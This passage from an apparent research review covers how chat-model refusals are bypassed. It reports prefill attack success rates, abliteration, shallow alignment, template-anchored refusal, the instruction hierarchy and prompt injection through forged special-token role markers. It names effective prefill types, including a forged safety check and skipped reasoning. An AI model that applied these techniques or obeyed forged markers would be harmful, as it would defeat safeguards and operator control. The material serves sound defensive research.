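| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

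The paper's text puts the best single prefill type above 90% for Qwen3-Next Instruct, but its detailed results give 87.2%. On all six models, five tries with the best prefill type beat 115 tries without one, so prefill access greatly helps an attacker who would otherwise just repeat the request. The study doesn't compare prefills with the best jailbreaks available through an ordinary messages API, so it doesn't show how much prefills help a more skilled attacker.

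Success rates on a broader set of 313 requests, covering topics such as fraud and disinformation, were similar but mostly a little lower. The best single type succeeded on 67% to 86% of these requests for five of the models, and on 42% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

### How to read the any-attempt figure

The any-attempt figure is a high-end measure, because even rare successes add up over 115 tries, and so do judging errors. If the judges wrongly passed one reply in 200, about 44% of requests would have at least one false success among their 115 replies.

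Without prefills, only one of the 179 requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded, so the judges can rarely have misclassified its plain refusals as harmful answers. Replies that begin to comply and then stop are harder to judge. A real attacker would also have to work out which of 115 replies was the successful one, a task the study leaves to the judges. The best-single-type figure is closer to what a practised attacker could expect, though it is also slightly generous because the researchers picked the best type for each model after seeing the results.

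Requiring both judges to agree lowers the measured success rate, sharply so for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best single attack type succeeded against that model on 87.7% of requests as judged by GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone, 97.2% as judged by Qwen3Guard alone, and 32.4% when both had to agree. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures are 96.6%, 100% and 96.1%. The two judges must often have flagged different replies from Qwen3-Next Thinking, so its apparent robustness depends heavily on the agreement requirement.

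Thirteen of the 50 models are base models, which have had no safety training, but prefills still made them more harmful. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate with five tries rose from 42.5% to 88.3%. The prefill probably helps by making it clear that an answer should follow. Some of the gain on chat models could have the same cause, so the figures may somewhat overstate how often a prefill overcomes a refusal.

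### Model size and the choice of opening

Struppek and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust to prefills. They base this on the any-attempt figure, but that figure is so close to 100% for most models that it could hardly show a difference. The best-single-type figure is more informative, and it mostly supports their conclusion. In the Qwen3 family, it falls from 81.6% for the smallest model to 55.3% at 14 billion parameters, then returns to 81.6% at 32 billion. In a later series of Qwen reasoning models, it rises with size, from 25.7% at 4 billion parameters to 43.0% at 235 billion.

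Llama 3 shows the clearest contrast. With five tries and no prefill, the attack success rate was 64.2% on the 1-billion-parameter chat model but only 23.5% on the 405-billion one. With the most effective prefill type, the rates were 87.2% and 91.1%. The larger model refused far more often without a prefill, but this gave it no protection once the caller had written the start of the reply.

The choice of opening mattered much more than model size. Across the six large models in the table, a generic promise to help succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Naming the topic of the request in the promise raised this to 47.1%. The three most successful types were the imitation system message (73.7%), the invented citation (67.5%) and the announcement of a list of steps (67.3%). Scrambled text and openings with punctuation or emoji scattered through them did badly.

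In the 2024 ChatBug tests, a generic opening succeeded 84.2% of the time on Llama-3. Developers may since have trained their models against the best-known phrases, although the two studies used different requests and judges. A defence tested only against a generic opening could look much stronger than it is. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that none of their three models naturally began a reply with "Sure", and they recommend testing defences against a range of openings.

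### Reasoning models

If a model reasons before answering, the caller can put the forced text at the start of the reasoning, or skip the reasoning and put the text at the start of the final answer. Struppek and colleagues used the first method for most reasoning models. When it worked on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen3 models, nearly all the harmful content appeared in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed in the final answer. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning often contained well-organised steps or working code. This is fair for open-weight models, whose users can read the reasoning, but customers of a service that hid the reasoning would see only the refusal.

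OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were much more resistant to forced reasoning. On the 120B model, the any-attempt success rate was 25.1%, and the most effective single prefill type reached 17.3%. The model usually explained briefly why it could not allow the request, then refused. But when the researchers inserted an empty reasoning stage and put the prefill in the final answer, the any-attempt success rate was at least 99% on both GPT-OSS models. Even without a prefill, skipping the reasoning raised the success rate over 115 tries from 0.6% to 29.6% on the 120B model. That model's refusals evidently depend a good deal on reasoning first.

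The researchers also wrote prefills for particular models. GPT-OSS tends to begin its reasoning with a short check of whether a request is allowed, so they imitated that check and had it conclude that the request was safe. This succeeded 92.2% of the time, with the reasoning stage still in use. A similar imitation succeeded 54.8% of the time on Qwen3-Next Thinking, and 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short, compared with 75.4% for all 23 general types together. The any-attempt figure is therefore an upper limit only for the prefills in the study, and a determined attacker could do better.

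*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) measured the separate effects of forced reasoning and a forced answer on three hosted models, using 100 AdvBench requests. A complete piece of harmful reasoning alone succeeded at most 1% of the time on any model. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a generic opening to the answer succeeded 19% of the time alone and 65% when it followed the harmful reasoning. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the figures were 78% and 99%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, no combination succeeded more than 1% of the time, so a prefill attack can fail almost completely even where the interface allows it.

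Brůna and colleagues think that forced reasoning failed when used alone because it ended with a finished sentence, which a refusal can still naturally follow. A refusal fits much less naturally after an unfinished sentence, as Vega and colleagues had suggested three years earlier. This also helps explain why Struppek and colleagues succeeded with prefills that only started the reasoning and left the model to fill in the harmful details.

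### What a prefill costs in accuracy

A prefill would be less useful to an attacker if it made the model less capable. Struppek and colleagues tested this with harmless mathematics problems from MATH-500 and hard science questions from GPQA Diamond. GPT-OSS 120B normally scored 96.2% on the mathematics problems. With its reasoning skipped, it lost between 10 and 54 percentage points under almost every type of prefill. The imitation system message, one of the most effective attacks, lowered the score by 17.4 points. On the science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points.

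Most of this loss seems to come from skipping the reasoning. The prefill that imitated the model's own safety check left the reasoning stage in place, and it lowered scores by only 4.8 points on mathematics and 4.1 on science. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on mathematics under most prefill types. The types that did lower their scores were mainly the scrambled ones, which were also weak attacks. An attacker who wants facts the model has memorised may not need its reasoning, but skipping it could make the answer to a harder technical problem much worse.

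### Prefills and abliterated models

Anyone with the weights can also use abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse. Struppek and colleagues ran each request five times without a prefill on three models that other people had already abliterated.

| Model | Abliterated, 5 tries | Best single prefill type, 5 tries | All prefill types, 115 tries | Whose answers a judge preferred |
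|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 78.2% | 32.4% | 75.4% | Abliterated, 92.2% of the time |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 91.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% | Abliterated, 85.8% of the time |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 98.3% | 90.5% | 100% | Prefilled, 86.9% of the time |

According to the paper, abliteration roughly matches the results of prefilling when all prefill types are available. However, the abliterated models needed only five tries to match them, so they did better for the same effort, especially on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefilling is still simpler for an attacker who has no edited copy of the model, because it doesn't change the weights and takes only a few lines of code.

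For the last column, the researchers chose each side's most helpful answer to each request, favouring longer ones, and asked GPT-5.2 which was clearer, more complete and more detailed. They call this comparison preliminary. The prefilled side probably had more answers to choose from, which would make the Qwen results more striking and the GPT-OSS result less so. Tailored prefills raised the prefilled Qwen3-Next Thinking's win rate to 28.5%.

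### Limits of the evidence

Struppek and colleagues note that their requests are mostly general questions that need little reasoning. They expect prefills to work on specialised technical requests too, but did not test this. They relied entirely on automatic judges. A manual inspection found a few errors in each direction, but these did not seem to affect the overall pattern. They also did not combine prefills with other jailbreaks, which might make the attacks stronger.

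They also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, since that would take sensitive expertise. They expect that most are, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. This inference is weakest for GPT-OSS with its reasoning skipped, because its accuracy on harmless questions fell sharply under the same conditions.

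## Why refusal depends on the start of the assistant's turn

Removing the template and writing the start of the reply both change the text around the point where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. Researchers have two explanations for why refusal is so sensitive to changes there. The first is that safety training changes the first few tokens of the reply far more than the rest. The second is that in the last few tokens of the template, just before the reply, models seem to collect the information they use to decide whether to refuse.

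### Shallow alignment

The idea of shallow alignment comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper's starting point is that refusals tend to begin with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse, Llama-2's 7B chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's 7B chat model with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

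To find out where safety training had changed these models, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model, token by token. They took harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 and gave both models the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, y₁ … yₖ₋₁. Let A(v) and B(v) be the probabilities that the aligned model and the base model then give to v as the next token. The per-token KL divergence at position k is

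Dₖ = Σᵥ A(v) log [A(v) / B(v)]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the two models make the same prediction, and it grows as their predictions move apart.

In a hypothetical example, suppose the first token can only be one that begins a refusal or one that begins an answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 30%, the divergence is about 1.14. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the choice might be between a token that starts a refusal and one that continues the answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token 55% and the base model gives it 50%, the divergence is only 0.005.

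In both real pairs of models, the divergence between the chat model and the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the two models' next-token predictions were similar.

Qi and colleagues then ran the opposite test. They gave the base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. They used GPT-4 to assess how many of the replies were harmful.

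| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these openings, the base models were about as safe as the chat models. This makes sense, because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" in a base model's training documents rarely go on to help. The base model has already learned to continue a refusal, so safety training only has to make it start one.

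### Why the rest of the reply barely changes

In the toy example of prefills, a model retrained to open with a refusal more often was no better at stopping once it had started to comply. Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary training has much the same effect, because it does little to shape what the model does after a harmful opening. In supervised training, the model imitates replies written by people, and people don't write replies that begin to give dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once those reliably open with a refusal, harmful openings almost never occur, so the model is almost never penalised for continuing them.

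Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add, in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, that training on the later tokens of a refusal teaches a base model little, because it already predicts them well once it has seen the beginning. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and settled at around 0.5, for both refusals and harmful answers.

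They also prove a bound. If the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions, which determines how far a training step can move them, is smaller than

C √(2ε)

where C is a constant that limits how strongly the model's raw outputs respond to its parameters. At ε = 0.02 the bound is 0.2C. At ε = 0.5, which is roughly what the researchers measured, it is C, and it no longer shows that the gradient is small. The theorem therefore covers an idealised case, and Lyu and colleagues present their measurements as a softer version of it. The argument from missing training examples needs no such assumption and is probably the stronger of the two.

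### Training on replies that begin badly

If the cause is missing examples, developers can add them. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a harmful request x comes with the first k tokens of a harmful answer h and then, abruptly, a refusal r. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They mixed these with harmless instructions x′ and the model's own earlier answers y′, so that it would stay useful, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

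0.2 × E[−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

where E is the average over the examples. The first term rewards turning back, and the second rewards answering harmless requests as before.

| Attack | Original model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
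| GCG suffix search, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix search, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the retrained model. The retrained model also diverged from its base model much further into a harmful answer than the original model did, so its alignment had become deeper.

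The prefill results overstate the model's robustness because the test used the same kind of prefill as the training, the opening of a harmful answer cut off partway. They don't show that the model would resist the imitation system messages and invented citations that worked best on large open-weight models in 2026. The results for GCG and sampling settings are more informative, since neither attack was in the training data. Both attacks became much less successful, though GCG still worked on nearly one request in five.

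A separate experiment in the paper supports the same explanation. Qi and colleagues trained the original chat model on 100 harmful answers, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The first few tokens changed most. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest, the final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose such a penalty, but someone who has the weights can leave it out.

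More recent work suggests that shallowness is a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much less likely alignment makes each token of a harmful answer. Between positions 20 and 100, well past the opening words, the average was 3.3 with the paper's baseline training and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, even the baseline made a typical token about 27 times less likely.

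A model decides early in its reply because of how developers trained it, and training can also move the point where the divergence peaks. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but its method has the model write an assessment of the conversation and a decision before it responds. The divergence then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

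### The last tokens of the template

Shallow alignment explains why prefills work, but it is a weaker explanation of why removing the template should matter, since the model still writes its own first token. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked at the tokens just before the reply, which are the end-of-turn marker and the assistant header (e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ in the notation of the six-part string). The model's internal states at the markers before the request can't contain any information about the request, because the model computes its state at each token only from that token and earlier ones.

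Leong and colleagues suspected that models had learned a shortcut. The same few tokens follow every request, so a model could collect information there about whether the request is harmful and rely on that instead of the request itself. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. They tested for it in six chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters: two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3 models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

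Attention heads move information between tokens by giving weights to earlier positions and copying information from them. The researchers measured these weights at the last token before the reply, for harmful and harmless requests of the same length. Many heads gave less weight to the request and more to the template when the request was harmful. In Llama-3-8B, one head attended to the word "tea" in a harmless request but to the role token "assistant" when the request was harmful.

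Llama-2 was an exception. The attention weight on the request fell by 0.178 on average, but the weight on the template rose by only 0.025. Most of the remaining weight went to the first token of the string, where heads often attend when they aren't retrieving anything. Leong and colleagues call this a supplement to their account, but it fits the account poorly.

Attention weights show only which positions a head attends to, so the researchers also intervened. They ran a harmful request through the model but replaced the information that certain heads would copy, from either the request or the template, with information from a harmless request. They measured the effect with a probe, a simple classifier that estimated from the model's internal state whether the model was about to comply. Replacing the template's information in a few heads shifted the probe's estimate strongly towards compliance,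 while replacing the request's information had little effect. In most models, a large gap between the two effects remained even when the researchers changed many heads.

The same replacement also worked on whole replies. On HarmBench, it did about as well as three established jailbreaks or better, without any change to the wording of the requests. Its advantage was clearest on the two Llama 3 models, which resisted the ordinary jailbreaks best. The researchers had picked the most effective share of heads for each model using a separate set of requests.

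These experiments show that information relevant to refusal passes through the template's last tokens. They are weaker evidence that safety is anchored there, because the tokens seem to carry more than information about whether a request is harmful. In one of the altered runs, Llama-3-8B began its reply by introducing a simple math problem, then gave the harmful answer. The phrase must have come from the harmless request. The intervention therefore gave the model partly wrong information about what the user had asked, which might also mislead a model with no special shortcut for safety.

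Any token that follows the request and has little meaning of its own may be able to hold the summary, not just the template's markers. In a small case study on Gemma-2-2B, a quotation mark at the end of the user's message played much the same role as the template's tokens. This could help explain why Llama-3 kept refusing when its markers were replaced with ChatML's, which its tokenizer splits into ordinary text.

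Leong and colleagues also tried to detach refusal from the template. They built a harmfulness probe at the template's tokens and applied it to each token of the reply. Whenever the probe's reading passed a threshold, they added a harmfulness signal to the model's internal state, which tends to trigger a refusal.

| Attack | Gemma-2-9B, before and after | Llama-3-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
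| Role-play prompt (AIM) | 89.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Generated suffixes (AmpleGCG) | 62.3% → 5.7% | 29.6% → 3.1% |
| Requests reworded by another model (PAIR) | 94.3% → 11.9% | 56.6% → 16.2% |

The paper gives no figures for how often the method makes a model refuse harmless requests, so its practical value is unclear. Leong and colleagues call it a proof of concept, since the shortcut stays in the weights, and they don't claim that every aligned model has such a shortcut. The more important result may be that the probe could detect in the reply a signal that the researchers had found in the template.

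### Inside a prefilled reply

None of these attacks was a prefill. A prefill leaves the request and every template token in place, so it is a good test of whether they are enough to produce a refusal. Kwon tested four small chat models on AdvBench requests, with and without a short phrase of agreement at the start of the reply. Kwon also used a probe to score each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), based on the model's internal state at the last prompt token.

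| Model | Refusals, no prefill | Refusals, prefill | Probe, harmful requests answered | Probe, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.12 |

The architecture guarantees that the model's recognition of harm, as measured in the table, survives the attack. The prefill comes after the prompt, and later tokens can't affect the state at earlier ones, so the probe reads exactly the same numbers with and without the attack, as Kwon says. The experiment does establish that these small models build a strong representation of harm and comply anyway.

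The model's representation of harm still seems to affect whether it refuses when the prefill is not too strong. With a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 requests and answered 29. In a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is modest and the sample is small.

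The probe gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but unsafe requests from another collection, with different wording, averaged only 0.49. No prefill could affect a monitor that reads the end of the prompt, but this probe would miss many harmful requests that don't resemble its training data.

To find where in the reply the attack takes effect, Kwon added the harm signal back to the model's internal state at different positions across the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it to the first half of this span, which covers the prefill and about seven tokens after it, raised refusals on Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3% to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. The prefill positions were essential, since adding the signal only to tokens the model had generated restored at most 3%.

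Not all of this effect is specific to harm. In a related run, the harm signal restored 48% of refusals, while random signals of the same size restored 14% on average and a few restored as many as 60%. In a second intervention, Kwon recorded how the model's state early in a refusal differed from its state early in a prefilled reply, and added that difference to new prefilled replies. Refusals rose to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. On Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69% with the recorded difference and 2% with the random change.

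A prefill might switch off something that safety training built, or the model might simply continue it as it would any other text. Kwon distinguished between these explanations by stopping the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill. As a control, he removed the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, blocking attention to the prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% for the control.

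He then repeated the test on the base model, which has no safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% in the control. On the 7B base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, with 66% in the control. The prefill therefore influences the rest of the reply in much the same way whether or not the model has had safety training. Most of this influence seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. Safety training mainly affects what happens when the prefill loses its influence. The chat model then often refuses, while the base model's text degrades.

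This is only part of the mechanism. Most replies from the 1.5B chat model still contained no refusal after the intervention, and the intervention could not affect the first generated token. On the 7B chat model, cutting the attention reduced harmful content but did not reliably restore refusals.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

This evidence could mean that a model's knowledge of what is harmful is tied to the template and inaccessible without it. It could also mean that the model recognises harm throughout the conversation but acts on it mainly at the start of its own turn.

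Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They had noticed that chat models may stop refusing a request when the template tokens after it are removed, which seems to favour the first reading. So they compared a model's internal state at the last token of the request with its state at the last token of the template.

The useful cases were the model's mistakes, when it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. When the model answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request was still similar to its state for other harmful requests. By the end of the template, its state had become similar to the one for harmless requests that it answers. The model therefore represented the request as harmful before the first template token after the request, and the decision to refuse formed over the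 template.

Zhao and colleagues supported this finding by adding each signal to the model's state while asking whether a harmless request could cause harm. The harm signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal signal left it at "No". This shows that the two signals differ, but the researchers infer too much from the second result. A signal that makes a model say things like "No" would produce that answer whether or not the model judged the request harmful.

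Prefills also count against the first reading, that the template holds the knowledge and its presence is enough to make a model refuse. Kwon's models almost never refused after a prefill, even with their templates intact. The 2024 ChatBug tests also count against this reading. Llama-3 refused almost everything in ChatML's markers, which it had not learned, but answered most requests in its own template after a prefill.

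Other evidence suggests that models detect harm while they are writing it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for signals of harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B's replies to three kinds of jailbreak, measuring each kind at the token where its signals peaked. Replies to a role-play prompt and to requests reworded by another model showed strong signals of both harm and refusal, much like other harmful text. The signals were weaker in replies to requests disguised as code. The researchers conclude that the refusal signal comes too late to turn the reply into a refusal.

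Their measurements show that the signal is present but do not establish that its timing is the problem. Kwon's experiment provides some evidence that timing matters, since the same harm signal restored many refusals early in the reply and almost none later. The two studies used different models and attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The second reading fits the evidence better, but it needs two corrections. One is that "throughout" is too strong for attacks that rewrite the request. Chua and colleagues found that reworded requests and disguised code both hid the harm from the model while it read the prompt, though the model partly recognized the harm later. A prefill can't hide the harm this way because it doesn't change the prompt.

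The start of the turn also matters less than the second reading suggests. Lyu and colleagues placed a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal, and the model could switch to a harmful answer even after many tokens of refusing. The model's most recent text seems to matter more than its position in the reply. The start stands out because developers trained the refusal there and because the reply has no earlier text to influence the model against refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the assistant header again partway through a harmful reply restores refusal. This fits both readings, because the header supplies the template's tokens and also creates a new start.

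On this account, the two uses of completion access weaken refusal at different steps. Removing the template eliminates the tokens at which a model usually decides to refuse after recognizing a harmful request. Refusal then depends on whether the model can make that decision at another token, which may be why results vary so much between models. A prefill leaves those tokens in place, but the caller has already chosen the opening of the response, so the decision comes too late to change it. A model can therefore be robust to one but not the other.

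### How far the small models carry

Almost all of this work studies the internals of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two models, of 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and Leong and colleagues studied none larger than 9 billion. Chua and colleagues found separate harm and refusal signals in five model families and extended their analysis to models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. The evidence that recognising harm is distinct from refusing is therefore stronger than the evidence about where a prefill takes effect.

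The prefill tests on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking showed that the behaviour isn't confined to small models, but its causes may differ in large ones. A large model might detect more kinds of harm, or keep checking its reply for longer, and still comply after a well-chosen opening.

These results are hardest to extend to reasoning models, because they can assess a request at length before the final answer begins. GPT-OSS 120B resisted most prefills in its reasoning but complied when researchers skipped the reasoning, which suggests that its decision depends more on the start of the reasoning than on the start of the answer. If so, this is the pattern *ShallowDefend* produced on purpose. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly every prefill that Brůna and colleagues tried, with or without forced reasoning. Outside researchers can't examine its internal states, so they can't tell whether its alignment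 is deeper, it decides at a different point, or a separate safeguard stopped the replies.

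## Role tokens and obedience to system instructions

A business that builds on a chat model usually gives it standing instructions, such as to answer only questions about cooking or to keep a price list private. Safety training puts refusals of dangerous requests into the model's weights, but these instructions are only in the prompt. The model is supposed to put them ahead of a customer's wishes because a role token marks them as coming from the business.

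### How models learn to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that chat models often gave an operator's system message the same priority as text from strangers, and that this made many attacks possible. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, the model's own earlier outputs and, last, the output of tools such as web searches.

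A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction when it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If an operator sets up a car-sales assistant and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the model should obey both instructions. If the customer tells it to become a gardening helper, it should ignore that instruction, or refuse if it can't continue otherwise.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks.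 The model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

Models may learn the same thing from ordinary training data, even if developers don't intend it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that in recorded conversations, assistants almost always follow the system message. Models therefore learn to give more weight to any text inside privileged markers, which makes correct labelling a security requirement.

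OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has these levels:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages |
| Developer | The company that builds the application |
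| User | The person using it |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages, and quoted text |

An operator's policy is a developer message in this scheme, because OpenAI reserves system messages for itself. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The current edition also updates the chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

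The Model Spec ranks messages but doesn't specify how the model recognises them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it avoids details such as internal token formats because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. The model can determine a message's rank only from its input string, so the ranking is only as reliable as the software that writes the role tokens.

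### When one caller writes every turn

Suppose that a recipe site tells its assistant to answer only questions about cooking, and a visitor asks how many moons Mars has. The site's software puts the policy in front of the six-part string:

x = b ⊕ r₀ ⊕ p ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

Here p is the policy, r₀ is the operator's role token, and the other symbols are defined as before. Because r₀ outranks r₁, the model should politely decline.

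If the visitor can write all of x, they can leave out the operator's turn, in which case no policy remains and the model should answer. They can also keep that turn and add a later operator turn that permits astronomy. The model should again answer, because the later of two equally ranked instructions takes precedence. In both cases the model follows the chain of command perfectly, since instructions are ranked by their role tokens and the visitor has chosen all of them.

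This risk is limited because the person with completion access is usually the developer, who could have changed the policy anyway. Developers can already write most turns through a messages API, though at OpenAI, completion access would also let them write the system messages that the company reserves for itself. A developer's own policy is at risk mainly if the developer passes a visitor's raw string to the model, or if the developer's software lets typed text turn into role markers. Root rules don't have to be stated in a message if the model was trained on them, so the relevant evidence for those rules comes from tests of refusal outside the template.

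Those tests counted refusals of harmful requests, so they are a poor guide to how well a model would follow an operator's policy. If the operator's role token is removed but the policy's wording stays, the model still has a clear instruction and may well follow it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites earlier studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. In the paper's own measurements, a model's internal signal that text was a system message weakened steadily with distance from the start of the string, and inserting system tags made no difference.

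Role tokens may matter less for obedience than the official ranking implies. No published experiment appears to have removed only the operator's role token from a current model's prompt and counted how often the model still followed the operator's policy. Any claim that models stop following operator policies outside the template is therefore an inference from refusal studies.

### One stream for markers and text

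Researchers have studied a related problem, prompt injection, much more closely. In prompt injection, the attacker controls only part of the string, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows instructions in that text when it should treat the text as data.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) explains prompt injection by comparing it to a weakness in early payphones. The phones signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice, so people made free calls by playing that tone on a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies fixed this by moving control signals to a separate channel, but a language model still receives role markers and content in one stream of tokens.

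A server can at least stop typed text from becoming a real marker. It can reject any message that contains a marker's spelling, as OpenAI's tokenizer library tiktoken can. It can delete the spelling, but must then check again, because the deletion may join two fragments into a new marker. Or it can encode the spelling as ordinary text. Qwen3's tokenizer, for example, can turn the twelve-character start-of-turn marker into one special token or six ordinary ones. Both versions look identical in a log (Zhan, Song and colleagues, *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, 2026).

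Common software doesn't always treat typed markers as ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues found that version 0.11.0 of vLLM turned them into real markers, in both user messages and tool results. An option in Hugging Face's tokenizers prevents this, but only for tokens that the model's developer has declared special, and markers around tool calls and tool results often aren't. Of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 have a tokenizer configuration that leaves such markers unprotected. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 70 vulnerabilities to forged template structure across 942 commercial agents.

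A more thorough fix is to encode trusted and untrusted text separately, using a tokenizer for the untrusted text that can't produce reserved tokens. The server then has to know where the untrusted text begins and ends, but a raw completion request arrives as one string with no such boundary.

### Real markers and imitations

Zhan and colleagues measured how much the real marker helps an attacker. They used InjecAgent, a test in which a tool result contains an instruction to call another tool, and wrapped that instruction in a forged system turn. They kept the text the same and changed only the tokens. The attack succeeded if the model called the attacker's tool.

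Splitting a marker into ordinary tokens also makes the prompt longer. As a control, the researchers kept the real markers and split ordinary words elsewhere until the token counts matched. They define the identity gap as

Δ = ASR(real markers, matched length) − ASR(split markers)

where ASR is the attack success rate. These are the results on 400 cases in which the attacker's tool does direct harm:

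| Model | Real markers | Real markers, matched length | Split markers | Plain labels such as "System:" | Δ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |

On three of the four models, the attack worked mostly because of the special token itself. On Llama, a split marker was even less effective than a plain label. Qwen3-8B was the exception because it could infer from the text that a new turn seemed to have begun. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning stage, the success rate with split markers fell to 35.8%, while the rate with real markers rose slightly.

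Deng and colleagues reported that splitting markers made no difference on Qwen3-8B, where the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result and attributed it to a ceiling effect, because the sample consisted of cases where the probability was already so high that it could hardly fall.

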